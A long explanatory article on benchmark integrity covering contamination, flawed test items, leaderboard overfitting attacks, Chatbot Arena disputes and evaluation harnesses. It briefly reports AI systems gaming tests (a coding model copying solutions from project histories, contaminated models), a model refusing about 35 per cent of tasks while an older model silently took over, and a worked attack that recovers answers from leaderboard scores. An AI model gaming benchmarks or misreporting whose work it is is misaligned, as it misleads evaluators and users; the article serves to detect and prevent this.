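The main drawback of renewing a test set is that scores from different years are hard to compare. If the best score falls from 70 to 62 when the items change, the new set may be harder or the old one may have leaked. The test's keeper can investigate by running a few older models on both sets, preferably downloadable models, since their developers cannot quietly alter copies that others have saved. If a model finished training before anyone wrote either set, any difference in its scores beyond chance must come from difficulty, because the model cannot have trained on leaked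 items.

### Items that models can answer but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing test items in a form that models can answer but cannot be trained on. The idea depends on how a transformer, the usual type of language model, processes text. It splits the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer stores two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses when processing later tokens. To begin an answer, the model needs only these stored numbers and the state of the question's last token just before the final layer, whereas ordinary training needs the tokens themselves.

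The keeper would run each question through a widely used "anchor" model and publish the stored numbers with the correct answer in plain text, but keep the question's wording secret. Because each model encodes text differently, evaluators would have to convert the anchor's numbers before another model could use them.

This position paper does not test the whole scheme. Al-Lawati and colleagues point to experiments in which researchers joined parts of different models and lost little performance, which makes translation plausible. But if a model scored badly, it would be hard to tell whether the model or the translation caused the low score. Attackers can also recover text from the stored numbers of some models, though this works much less well on many newer designs. The method does not suit long conversations or tasks in which a model acts and then responds to what happens.

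A more serious problem is that the proposed translation requires the internal weights of both models. Few companies would give these to a keeper, so the developer would probably have to run its own test. A determined cheat could also feed in the stored numbers as fixed input and train the model to produce the published answers. Al-Lawati and colleagues claim only that their scheme resists standard training methods. If it works, it might prevent accidental contamination, but it would do much less to stop a developer who wanted to cheat.

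### When secrecy hides a test's own mistakes

The strongest argument against hidden items is that outsiders cannot see when they are wrong. One example is FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark that OpenAI funded and Epoch AI maintains. In May 2026 Epoch announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems, with 135 corrected and 12 removed, leaving 338.

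Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements, reports that scores rose after the correction while rankings stayed broadly similar. Anyone comparing models was therefore not badly misled, but the original scores understated how much mathematics the models could do. Such errors matter more as models improve. A model that can solve a quarter of the problems loses only a few points to wrong answer keys, but one that can solve them all might have scored only about two-thirds.

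Publishing the items does not guarantee that anyone will find the mistakes sooner. SWE-bench Verified is a public set of 500 tasks in which a model must fix real faults in open-source software, and automated tests check the fix. OpenAI made it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and keeping those judged sound. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that many of the tasks it had kept were faulty.

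OpenAI picked out 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. Often the automated tests checked for details that were missing from the task description. In one case they required a function called "get_annotation", so a correct fix that used any other name would fail. The faulty tasks amount to about 82 of the full 500, or 16 per cent. A model that solved everything else would score about 84 per cent, and the best published score at the time was 80.9. OpenAI also found signs that some of the solutions were in models' training data.

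OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro to developers instead, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing its 731 public tasks. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* puts the share of broken tasks at 27.4 per cent based on a mostly automated review, and at 34.1 per cent based on a separate review by engineers. People reviewed only the 286 tasks that an initial filter had flagged, so some of the rest may also be broken.

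The best models had nevertheless reached 80.3 per cent on these tasks. If about 30 per cent of them are broken, the models must have passed some of the broken ones. One possible reason is that some tests are too lenient and accept incomplete fixes. Another is that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which is why the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

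OpenAI competes on both benchmarks, and its first audit could have favoured its own model. The audit examined only tasks that o3 tended to fail, so it could find tests that wrongly rejected good answers but had little chance of finding tests that wrongly accepted o3's bad ones. Dropping the faulty tasks would also have raised o3's score. The same report cites GDPval, which OpenAI created, as an example of a better approach. But it also describes contamination in OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, and the second audit did look for lenient tests. The tasks are public, so a rival can repeat either audit, but outsiders cannot check most of FrontierMath in this way.

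### Letting outsiders check hidden items

A keeper can let outside reviewers see hidden items under a confidentiality agreement, provided they do not work for a company in the ranking. The reviewers need only check a random sample. If 42 per cent of the items are faulty and a reviewer notices only half of the faults, the chance of finding none in a sample of 30 is 0.79³⁰, or less than one in a thousand. If only 10 per cent are faulty, the chance is about one in five, so a clean result from 30 items rules out a very high fault rate but not a moderate one. FrontierMath problems take experts hours or days to solve, so checking even 30 could take weeks, but that costs much less than commissioning hundreds of problems and later finding that many are wrong.

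The reviewers have to examine the individual test items. ARC Prize has a panel of three outside academics who review its methods, data security and rules for publication. This is useful, but ARC Prize describes the review as high-level, so it would probably not catch a wrong answer key.

Sample items help readers understand what kind of questions a test contains. Epoch, for example, has published twelve FrontierMath problems. Twelve are too few to estimate an error rate, since the standard error would be about 14 percentage points even if Epoch had chosen them at random. Test keepers are also tempted to publish their best items.

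Publishing the whole set when it is retired allows a much more thorough check, but too late for anyone who has already relied on the scores. To make the release useful, the keeper should also publish the models' answers, keep a numbered record of corrections and recalculate old scores where possible. Epoch still provides results for the first version of FrontierMath and has rescored a selection of notable models on the second. Some items, such as photographs of real people's faces, may never be suitable for release, and outsiders can check those only by reviewing them in confidence.

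## Limiting what repeated scoring gives away

Each score that a keeper reports reveals a little about the answer key, even if the keeper keeps every test item secret. One score reveals almost nothing, but a developer who submits hundreds of entries can combine their scores to produce a large gain that doesn't reflect real improvement.

### Recovering answers from scores alone

Suppose a hidden test has 1,000 yes/no items, and someone who knows nothing about the subject fills in 500 answer sheets by tossing coins. This attacker submits them all and learns each sheet's score. The best sheet will probably have about 55 per cent right. The attacker can do much better by combining the sheets:

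1. Keep every sheet that scored at least half.
2. Reverse every answer on the sheets that scored below half. On a yes/no test, a sheet with 48 per cent right has 52 per cent right once reversed.
3. For each item, give the answer that most of the 500 sheets now give, and toss a coin if they tie.

The combined sheet should score about 71 per cent on these 1,000 items, and 50 per cent on fresh ones.

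To see why, call the number of items n and the number of sheets k. A random sheet gets half the items right on average, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n), or about 1.6 percentage points here. Once the attacker has reversed the bad sheets, every sheet is at or above half. On a bell curve the average distance from the middle is √(2/π) standard deviations, so the average sheet now scores:

1/2 + √(2/π) × 1/(2√n) = 1/2 + 1/√(2πn)

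That is only 51.3 per cent, but the attacker has 500 such sheets, and their errors are independent. On any one item, the number of sheets with the right answer averages k/2 + k/√(2πn), with a standard deviation of about √k/2. The average is therefore above k/2, the number needed for a majority, by this many standard deviations:

(k/√(2πn)) ÷ (√k/2) = √(2k/πn)

The majority is right with probability Φ(√(2k/πn)), where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below a point z standard deviations above the mean. For k = 500 sheets and n = 1,000 items, that is Φ(0.56), or 71 per cent. The scores contain no information about any other items, so the attacker is still guessing on a fresh test.

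| Sheets submitted | Expected score, 1,000 items | Expected score, 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 51% |
| 100 | 60% | 53% |
| 500 | 71% | 57% |
| 1,000 | 79% | 60% |

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simpler version in which the attacker discards the low-scoring sheets instead of reversing them. This version uses only about half the sheets and would reach roughly 65 per cent in this example.

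The result is surprising because the usual statistics seem to rule it out. For a sheet that somebody fixed before seeing any scores, Hoeffding's inequality says that the chance of its test score missing its true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2exp(−2nε²). The union bound says that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their separate chances. For k fixed sheets, the chance that any score misses by more than ε is therefore at most:

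2k × exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)), which is 0.07 for 500 sheets and 1,000 items. With 95 per cent probability, all 500 scores are within about 7 percentage points of their true values.

This holds for the attacker's 500 random sheets too. It fails for the 501st, which the attacker built from the other scores and which misses by 21 points. If every sheet were fixed in advance, the formula would allow a miss that large only with about 10³⁸ sheets or more. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) makes the same distinction. Someone who designs all their models before testing any has little to worry about on a typical test set of 10,000 items or more. The danger comes from designing a model after seeing earlier results.

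### Submission limits, rounding and a final set

The simplest defence is to allow fewer submissions. Cutting them from 500 to 10 reduces the false gain on 1,000 items from 21 points to 3. But honest teams also lose feedback, and to enforce the limit the keeper has to know who is behind each account.

Rounding the scores is much less useful. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack still works if each reported score is within 1/√n of the exact one, where n is the number of test items. For 1,000 items, that is about 3 percentage points. Kaggle was rounding to the fifth decimal place at the time. Rounding to whole percentages would not stop the attack on a test of this size, and much coarser rounding would hide most real improvements.

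A private final set, like the one Kaggle uses to decide its winners, works better because nobody has had any feedback from it. The attacker's combined sheet would score about 50 per cent on it. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends ranking contestants only on items for which they have never received a score.

However, this protects only the final ranking, and the public ranking can still mislead anyone who follows it in the meantime. The set is also fully private only the first time it is used, so reusing it in later contests, as ARC Prize did with its first puzzle test, gives less protection.

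### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt wanted a public leaderboard that would stay accurate however many times people submitted. In their method, the Ladder, the keeper does the following for each team:

1. Choose a step size η, such as one percentage point.
2. Score each new submission without showing the result.
3. If it beats the team's best published score by more than η, publish the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
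4. Otherwise, show the old best score again and nothing else.

A team's published score can rise only about 1/η times before it reaches 100 per cent. Everything the team learns from the leaderboard therefore fits into a short message listing which submissions raised the score, and to what. Blum and Hardt show that after k submissions this message is at most about (1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits long. This limits the number of possible messages, so even a team that reacts to every reply could submit only a limited number of different sheets. The union bound can then cover all of those sheets as if the team had fixed them in advance.

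A larger step gives less away but makes the published score cruder. With the best compromise, the error is at most of the order of:

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

Under ordinary scoring, the attack produces an error of the order of (k/n)^(1/2). But k appears in the Ladder's bound only inside a logarithm, so a hundred times as many submissions raise the bound only slightly. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below the order of (log(k)/n)^(1/2).

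The guarantee is weak for small tests. With 1,000 items and 500 submissions, the full formula allows an error of about 35 points at 95 per cent confidence, even with the best step size. That is more than the damage the attack does to an ordinary leaderboard. With 100,000 items, the error falls to about 7 points.

The Ladder did far better in simulation than this worst case. For practical use, Blum and Hardt replaced the fixed step with a statistical test, so that the keeper publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. When they attacked a leaderboard based on 4,000 labels, the error of ordinary scoring grew quickly with the number of submissions, while the Ladder's stayed within the range expected from chance. Each new best score is harder for a random sheet to beat, so very few sheets give the attacker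 any information.

They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions by 200 teams in a real Kaggle contest on predicting photo quality. A few neighbouring teams in the top ten changed places, but the differences between them were not statistically significant. Little overfitting had occurred in that contest, so the experiment shows only that using the Ladder would not have harmed it.

The method has other limits. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that if one contestant holds several accounts, the number of test items needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) presents an improved algorithm and a new attack that exposes the weakness of earlier algorithms. Honest contestants may also find the Ladder frustrating, because they can't tell whether a failed idea made their program slightly better or much worse.

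### The reusable holdout

Cynthia Dwork, Hardt and others proposed a different defence in 2015, mainly for scientists who keep reusing the same data. *The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) introduces the problem with a cartoon in which researchers test so many colours of jelly bean that one eventually appears linked to acne.

The analyst has the training data, and the keeper has both the training data and a held-out set. When the analyst asks how accurate a model is, the keeper works out the answer on both sets and compares them:

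- If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, which the keeper varies slightly at random, the keeper returns the training answer. The analyst already had that and learns only that the two roughly agree.
- If they differ by more, the keeper returns the held-out answer with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the keeper retires the set.

A random answer sheet scores about 50 per cent on both sets, so the attacker would nearly always get back a number that reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. The added noise keeps any single item from noticeably affecting a reply. The technique comes from differential privacy, which statisticians use to publish figures about a population without exposing individuals. The keeper can answer very many questions, provided few of them uncover overfitting.

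This suits a laboratory whose training and test data come from the same source, but it is less suitable for a public benchmark of language models. Developers train these models on material very different from the test, so the training and test scores would often differ for reasons other than overfitting, and the budget would soon run out.

### Baidu's extra submissions

The best-known breach of a submission limit occurred in ImageNet's yearly contest, in which programs identify what is in a photograph. The rules allowed two submissions a week to the test server, or about 48 between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015. According to ImageNet (2015), a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions in that period, including more than 40 within five days in March.

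Ren Wu, who led the work, told AIwire (2015) that he had understood the limit to apply to each person. The team's paper had five authors, so by his count they could have made about 260 submissions. The wording he quoted does say "you" and not "your team". But even on his reading, five people submitting twice a week could have made only ten submissions a week, and in its busiest period the team made 40 in five days.

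*Rule breach gets Baidu team sidelined in AI contest* (2015) reports that the organisers asked the team to stay out of the contest for a year and said it would be unfair to compare its results with other people's. Baidu's own review found that a team leader had told junior engineers to exceed the limit. VentureBeat's *Baidu fires researcher who told subordinates to break rules in image recognition* reports that the company dismissed Wu.

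The unfair gain was probably small. If a program gets 5 per cent of 50,000 images wrong, the standard error of its score is about 0.1 percentage points. Picking the highest-scoring of 200 equally good versions would raise the score by about a quarter of a point. That could still decide a close contest, which is reason enough to enforce the limit.

### How much overfitting happens in practice

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an early paper on the theory, claimed that Kaggle contests frequently revealed significant overfitting to the public part of the test, based on individual contests and complaints in Kaggle's forums. In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues checked the claim properly and mostly did not find such overfitting. Moritz Hardt, who had helped devise the majority-vote attack, was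 a co-author of the 2019 paper.

One study compared the public and private scores in 120 classification contests with at least 1,000 submissions each. If contestants had overfitted, their public scores would have kept rising while their private scores stalled. In the 34 contests that used plain accuracy, the two nearly always rose together. The average gap between them was mostly within 2 points, and was in the contestants' favour about as often as against them.

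Five contests had larger gaps, but all had obvious defects. One had not divided its items at random, and others had very few items, such as a public set of 90 or a private set of 100. Roelofs and colleagues found some signs of overfitting among the top tenth of submissions, which contestants had presumably tuned the most, but the effect was typically less than one point.

The busiest contest had 35,247 submissions and about 249,000 public items. On yes/no items, the majority-vote attack with that many submissions could have produced a false gain of about 12 points, but the contest's public and private scores were almost identical.

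The forum complaints may instead have been about drops in rank at the end of a contest that were due to chance. When hundreds of teams have nearly equal scores, a little random variation is enough to reorder them.

There are several reasons why practice is so much milder than the worst case:

- Most people use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest version is clearly better than their last. Blum and Hardt point out that this amounts to running the Ladder on oneself.
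- Competing models tend to make the same mistakes, which *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers as an explanation. If two models are each right on 80 per cent of 1,000 items and their errors are unrelated, the gap between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points. If only one of them is right on just 5 per cent of items, it is 0.7 points, so there is less luck to select for.
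- Many tests offer more than two answers, a protection that *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) examines. Knowing that a yes/no answer is wrong reveals the right one. Knowing that a photograph does not show a terrier leaves hundreds of other possibilities.

Tuning can still replace settings with ones that score better on the data used for choosing but worse on other data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found this in about 40 per cent of the automatic searches it examined for a learning program's best settings. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes tuning on the test set itself as common practice, but attributes most of the drop in scores on fresh versions of two famous image tests to differences between the old and new images.

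Roelofs and colleagues question whether limits on reusing a test set make machine learning more reliable. Their data can't resolve this because they come from Kaggle competitions, which already restricted submissions and awarded prizes on the private set. Contestants had little to gain from an inflated public score and risked losing a prize if they trusted it. A company that can advertise its public score has more to gain from an inflated one.

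"A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning" suggests that a test needs at least 10,000 items to be reasonably safe from adaptive overfitting. Many current AI benchmarks have a few hundred or fewer. The people who run them should probably limit feedback, even if Kaggle's contests would have been fine without such limits.

### Publishing only the best of many tests

Selective disclosure can inflate a score even if the developer learns nothing from the earlier tests. If N versions are equally good and each score includes random error, the best score will on average exceed their true level by the following amounts.

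| Versions tested | Expected excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 27 | 2.0 |
| 50 | 2.2 |

Most of the inflation comes from the early versions, so a limit of ten still allows three-quarters of what 27 would. To remove the inflation, the keeper has to publish every result, make developers commit to one version in advance, or test the chosen version again.

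If the versions differ in quality, part of the gain is real. Suppose their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so does the measurement error. The top scorer of 27 versions will score about 28 points above the average, and will keep about half of that lead on a new test.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

These two parts of the gain are central to an argument about Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. Its users vote between anonymous answers, and the site fits the votes to the Bradley–Terry model, in which each competitor i has a strength πᵢ, and i beats j with probability:

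πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

It then converts the strengths into points. A lead of 10 points means users prefer the leading model about 51 per cent of the time, and a lead of 100 points means about 64 per cent. Users keep writing new prompts, so there is no fixed answer key to recover.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that developers could still distort the ranking. They analysed 2 million votes from January 2024 to April 2025, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models, and they say their complaint grew out of that experience.

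They found that some developers were testing many unreleased models under false names and could keep the results private. They collected about 5,800 votes from the site, asked the models to identify themselves, and counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

They measured the effect by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models scoring in between. They also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

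Arena, as the site is now called, replied that the scores of the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the gap was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the objection, because a developer who is free to publish just the higher score benefits from that noise.

The size of the effect is harder to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it, and their paper says in one place that testing 10 variants adds about 100 points and in another that testing 20 adds about 50. Arena objected that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which Singh and colleagues chose. The objection is fair, because the two figures imply standard deviations among the variants of about 65 and 27 points, and neither comes from Meta's actual variants.

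Arena itself estimates a gain of 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points, so the luckiest of 50 identical models should gain about 14. With only 1,000 votes, the luckiest of 27 would gain about 22, which is larger than some leads developers have boasted about.

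Arena also argued that private testing helps developers to find the model that people like best. This is reasonable to the extent that the gain is genuine. But comparing the best of 27 variants from one company with a single entry from another is unfair, and Arena's voters may not want what other customers want. In April 2025 an experimental version of Llama 4 reached second place. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta's public version did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its rules.

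### Who gets the data, and which models stay

Singh and colleagues also complained that large developers received far more of the users' prompts. They estimated that Google got about 19 per cent of the data and OpenAI about 20 per cent, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 30 per cent. Arena said that open models made up 40.9 per cent, and accused the study of counting only 8.8 per cent. The two sides mostly disagree about what counts as open. Singh and colleagues separate downloadable models from fully open-source ones, and their figures for the two add up to 38.6 per cent.

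The prompts are useful because users repeat themselves. About 7 per cent of the prompts in December 2024 reappeared word for word in January. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on mixtures with 0, 30 and 70 per cent Arena data. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts taken from the site, the copies beat a Llama model 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 per cent of the time, respectively. Their scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly.

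Arena objected that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, whereas people vote on the real site. The study cites a 98.6 per cent correlation between the two rankings to justify using ArenaHard. But that figure comes from other models, and the agreement may be weaker for a model trained specifically on Arena's prompts. The experiment is good evidence that the data help on similar prompts, though the win rate may not double when people vote.

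Singh and colleagues also complained that Arena had stopped showing 205 models to users but had officially listed only 47 of them. Users' prompts change over time, and the share in English fell from over 80 per cent to nearly half in under two years. A model removed early keeps a rating based on the older mix of prompts, which can also distort the ratings of the models it was compared with. Arena promised to mark retired models clearly, and now keeps a public list of them.

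### Arena's new rules and its new owners

Arena denied that private testing had been secret, saying its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. But it also promised to state explicitly that every developer may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier wording had not been clear enough.

The policy Arena (2026) published in April still allows this, "subject to our system's constraints". Arena sends the results to the developer privately and then removes the model. If the developer later releases the model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version. For models on early release, the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical. Once a test of a public model has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the score.

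Fresh votes remove much of the luck in a model's score, but they only dilute it if Arena pools them with the earlier votes. A model that gained 13 points by luck in its first 3,000 votes would still have about 8 of them after 2,000 more. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every private result permanently and to cap the number of variants, perhaps at three at a time, but the 2026 policy includes neither measure.

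Meanwhile, the research project has become a valuable company. It raised $100 million in May 2025, and Génération-NT's *LMArena devient incontournable dans l'évaluation des IA* puts its valuation in that round at $600 million. In September 2025 it began selling detailed evaluations to AI laboratories and other firms. LMArena (2026), published under the company's earlier name, announced another $150 million in January 2026 at a valuation of $1.7 billion, and named OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories the company works with. UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation* reports that it raised a further $200 million in October from investors led by Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures. Its annualised revenue had reached $100 million in June.

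Arena describes itself as a neutral third party, but like Scale, it now sells services to companies it ranks. One advantage it has over Scale is that anyone can run its published ranking code on the portion of the votes it releases, though outsiders cannot do the same for the private tests. If Arena will not publish those results, it could at least state beside each score how many variants the developer tried, so that readers could allow for luck.

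## Running the test without handing it over

The model and the questions must be on the same computer for the model to answer them, so either the developer gives the model to the test's keeper or the keeper sends the questions to the developer's servers.

A developer that hands over a model risks theft. Anyone with suitable computers and a copy of the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without paying and try to remove its safeguards. The keeper needs enough hardware to run the model and good enough security to protect what may be the company's most valuable property, but most keepers are small organisations that have neither.

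A keeper that sends out its questions risks spoiling the test. People who sit the SAT remember only some of the questions, but, as Truong and colleagues point out, a company's servers receive the full text of every question and can log it. The logs could end up in training data without anybody intending to cheat, and the keeper would probably never find out.

### Vendors that hand over their software

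NIST, the American standards agency that runs TREC, has long tested face recognition by having vendors send in their programs:

1. NIST sets the software interface, hardware and operating system for every vendor, in documents such as NIST's *FRVT Ongoing 1:1*.
2. The vendor adapts its program to the interface and, according to Biometric Update, puts it through a validation package.
3. The vendor encrypts and signs the program and sends it in compiled form, which a computer can run but people cannot easily read.
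4. NIST runs the program on images that only its own researchers can access, as Potomac Officers Club's *NIST Helping Facial Recognition Companies Solve Identity Spoofing Issues* reports.
5. NIST publishes all the results under the vendor's name.

In its *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021), NIST promises to protect vendors' software as it protects its own confidential information. It may not pass the software to anyone else without permission, or use it for anything except the test and any re-runs needed to correct errors. Vendors can withdraw without leaving a record only until NIST receives their software, so they cannot enter ten versions and reveal only the best, as developers could on Chatbot Arena.

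NIST allows one submission every four months on the main tracks of its face evaluation programme (*Face Technology Evaluations*, programme web page, 2016). A vendor that entered every time it could would get 30 scores in ten years, which would reveal very little about the test images.

The program a vendor submits to NIST may not be one it sells, so buyers should check that they are getting the tested version. Vendors have a strong reason to take part because many contracts require a NIST evaluation or treat it as a minimum. Few buyers have that leverage over AI developers, whose models are also much harder to run than a face recognition program.

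Kaggle and ARC Prize run their offline contests in a similar way. ARC Prize also verifies open-source entries from outside its contest. These may use rented computers, so the foundation first reads the code to make sure it does not log the tasks or contact unknown services.

### Questions that go to the developer

Keepers usually test commercial models through an *API*, which lets one program send requests to another company's servers. ARC Prize relies on *zero data retention* agreements, in which the companies promise not to keep its tasks. It also leaves web search off, because a model's search queries could reveal the tasks to others. These terms are in regular use, but the keeper has to trust the company to follow them because it cannot inspect the company's servers.

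A company can also change its terms. In June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers for 30 days on its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to defend against misuse. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that this overrode existing zero-retention agreements, although Anthropic said it would not train on the data and would log any human access. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 under that rule.

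Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that Anthropic introduced safeguards for business customers in September and described them as equivalent to zero retention. These might also satisfy the keeper of a held-out test.

The keeper also cannot be certain which model is answering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test called Agents' Last Exam, in which Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over partway through. Anthropic's system recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so a keeper who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work. The evaluators noticed the switch and reported the full set of tasks separately from those that Fable 5 had completed alone.

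### Hardware that could hide both secrets

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a *secure enclave*, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In principle, a keeper and a developer could use one to test a model without either seeing the other's secret:

1. They agree on a program that loads the model, puts the questions to it, marks the answers and outputs only the score.
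2. The chip issues a signed statement of exactly which program is running in the enclave, and both sides check it.
3. The developer sends the weights and the keeper sends the questions, encrypted so that only the agreed program can read them.
4. The program runs the test, releases the score and erases everything else.

The developer could also publish a digital fingerprint of the weights, which would help show whether the model it later sells is the one that was tested.

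Cloud companies already rent out machines with enclaves for sensitive data, but using them to rank commercial AI models still seems to be mostly a proposal. Both sides would have to trust the chip's maker, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from such chips, especially with physical access to the machine. A large model runs on many processors, and all of them would need protection. If the enclave releases only the score, nobody can check the answers for marking errors or cheating, so the arrangement suits multiple-choice questions better than long tasks.

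### Who chooses the harness

Even if nobody leaks anything, the harness can change a score a great deal. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, on the interactive games of ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and condenses the history when it grows too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for the semi-private games, with costs here to the nearest thousand dollars:

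| Reasoning setting | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Adapter: score | Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,000 | 98.6% | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,000 | 98.4% | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | $41,000 | 99.9% | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,000 | 98.4% | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,000 | 98.0% | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | $50,000 | 96.7% | $23,000 |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different reasoning settings, but at the maximum setting the gap is still 36 points. Astra did better in OpenAI's harness with reasoning set to "none" than in the standard harness with reasoning set to maximum.

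Oddly, Astra scored twice as high in the standard harness with no reasoning as with a little. Perhaps a model puts more into its notes when it has no private reasoning to lose. But ARC Prize runs each setting only once, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

OpenAI had complained in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the standard harness discarded the private reasoning of its earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out each game from scratch at every turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

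This argument is a good one, even though it benefits OpenAI. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's products, and neither contains any information about the games. A shared harness can still put some models at a disadvantage, in this case those trained to rely on their earlier reasoning. ARC Prize replies that the standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the adapter measures how well a model does with its maker's own tools. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels them.

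Readers still mixed up scores from different harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. With both models on the standard harness, the rise was still large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

Other tests are also sensitive to the harness. Epoch AI reports that changing it moved scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 percentage points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions, one model's average score ranged from 74 to 80 per cent across different prompts and randomness settings. That spread could be chance, since the standard error on 198 questions is about 3 points.

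The choice of API provider mattered far more. Many companies host the same downloadable models, so Epoch ran several models through different hosts. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports that one of them, GLM-4.6, scored around 80 per cent on GPQA-Diamond with some hosts and below 40 with others. Some hosts cut answers short or returned empty ones, and others rejected requests that came too quickly. Epoch retried each failed question up to three times and then counted it as wrong. It did this to show how much hosts differ, and does not normally score models this way. A careless tester who did the same would blame the model for the host's errors.

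The developer's own API is usually the best guide to how a model should perform. But Epoch warns that it often has weaker data security than other hosts, so whoever runs a private test may have to choose between scoring the model accurately and keeping the questions secret.

Whoever chooses the harness settings should not gain from the score, because so many of those settings affect it. A developer who tries several harnesses and reports the best result is disclosing selectively, even if each run is honest. Developers also have little reason to look for mistakes that raise their scores. The Decoder describes a fairly small coding model, IQuest-Coder, that beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. The test environment apparently contained the later history of each software project, and the model had copied the solutions from it. An outside developer found the fault, but only after the score had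 attracted a lot of attention.

A sensible compromise is for the keeper to run every model in the same harness, then run each model again with its developer's preferred settings and report that as a separate, labelled result. Developers should have to submit those settings before anyone runs the hidden items, and ordinary customers should be able to use the same settings.

Running everything twice is expensive. At list prices, the twelve Astra runs cost nearly $360,000. ARC Prize's testing policy caps each semi-private run at $10,000, but all twelve cost more. The foundation may have had good reasons to make an exception for an important model, but a test's keeper should explain why it departs from a published rule. The foundation also accepts donations of computing credits from AI companies. It discloses these donations and says they give the companies no influence, but at these prices a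 small non-profit may find it hard to do without them.

### Who decides what counts as cheating

The tester also needs a rule for answers that a model obtained in a forbidden way. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, faced this problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It summarises such tests as a *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person and fits a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of different lengths.

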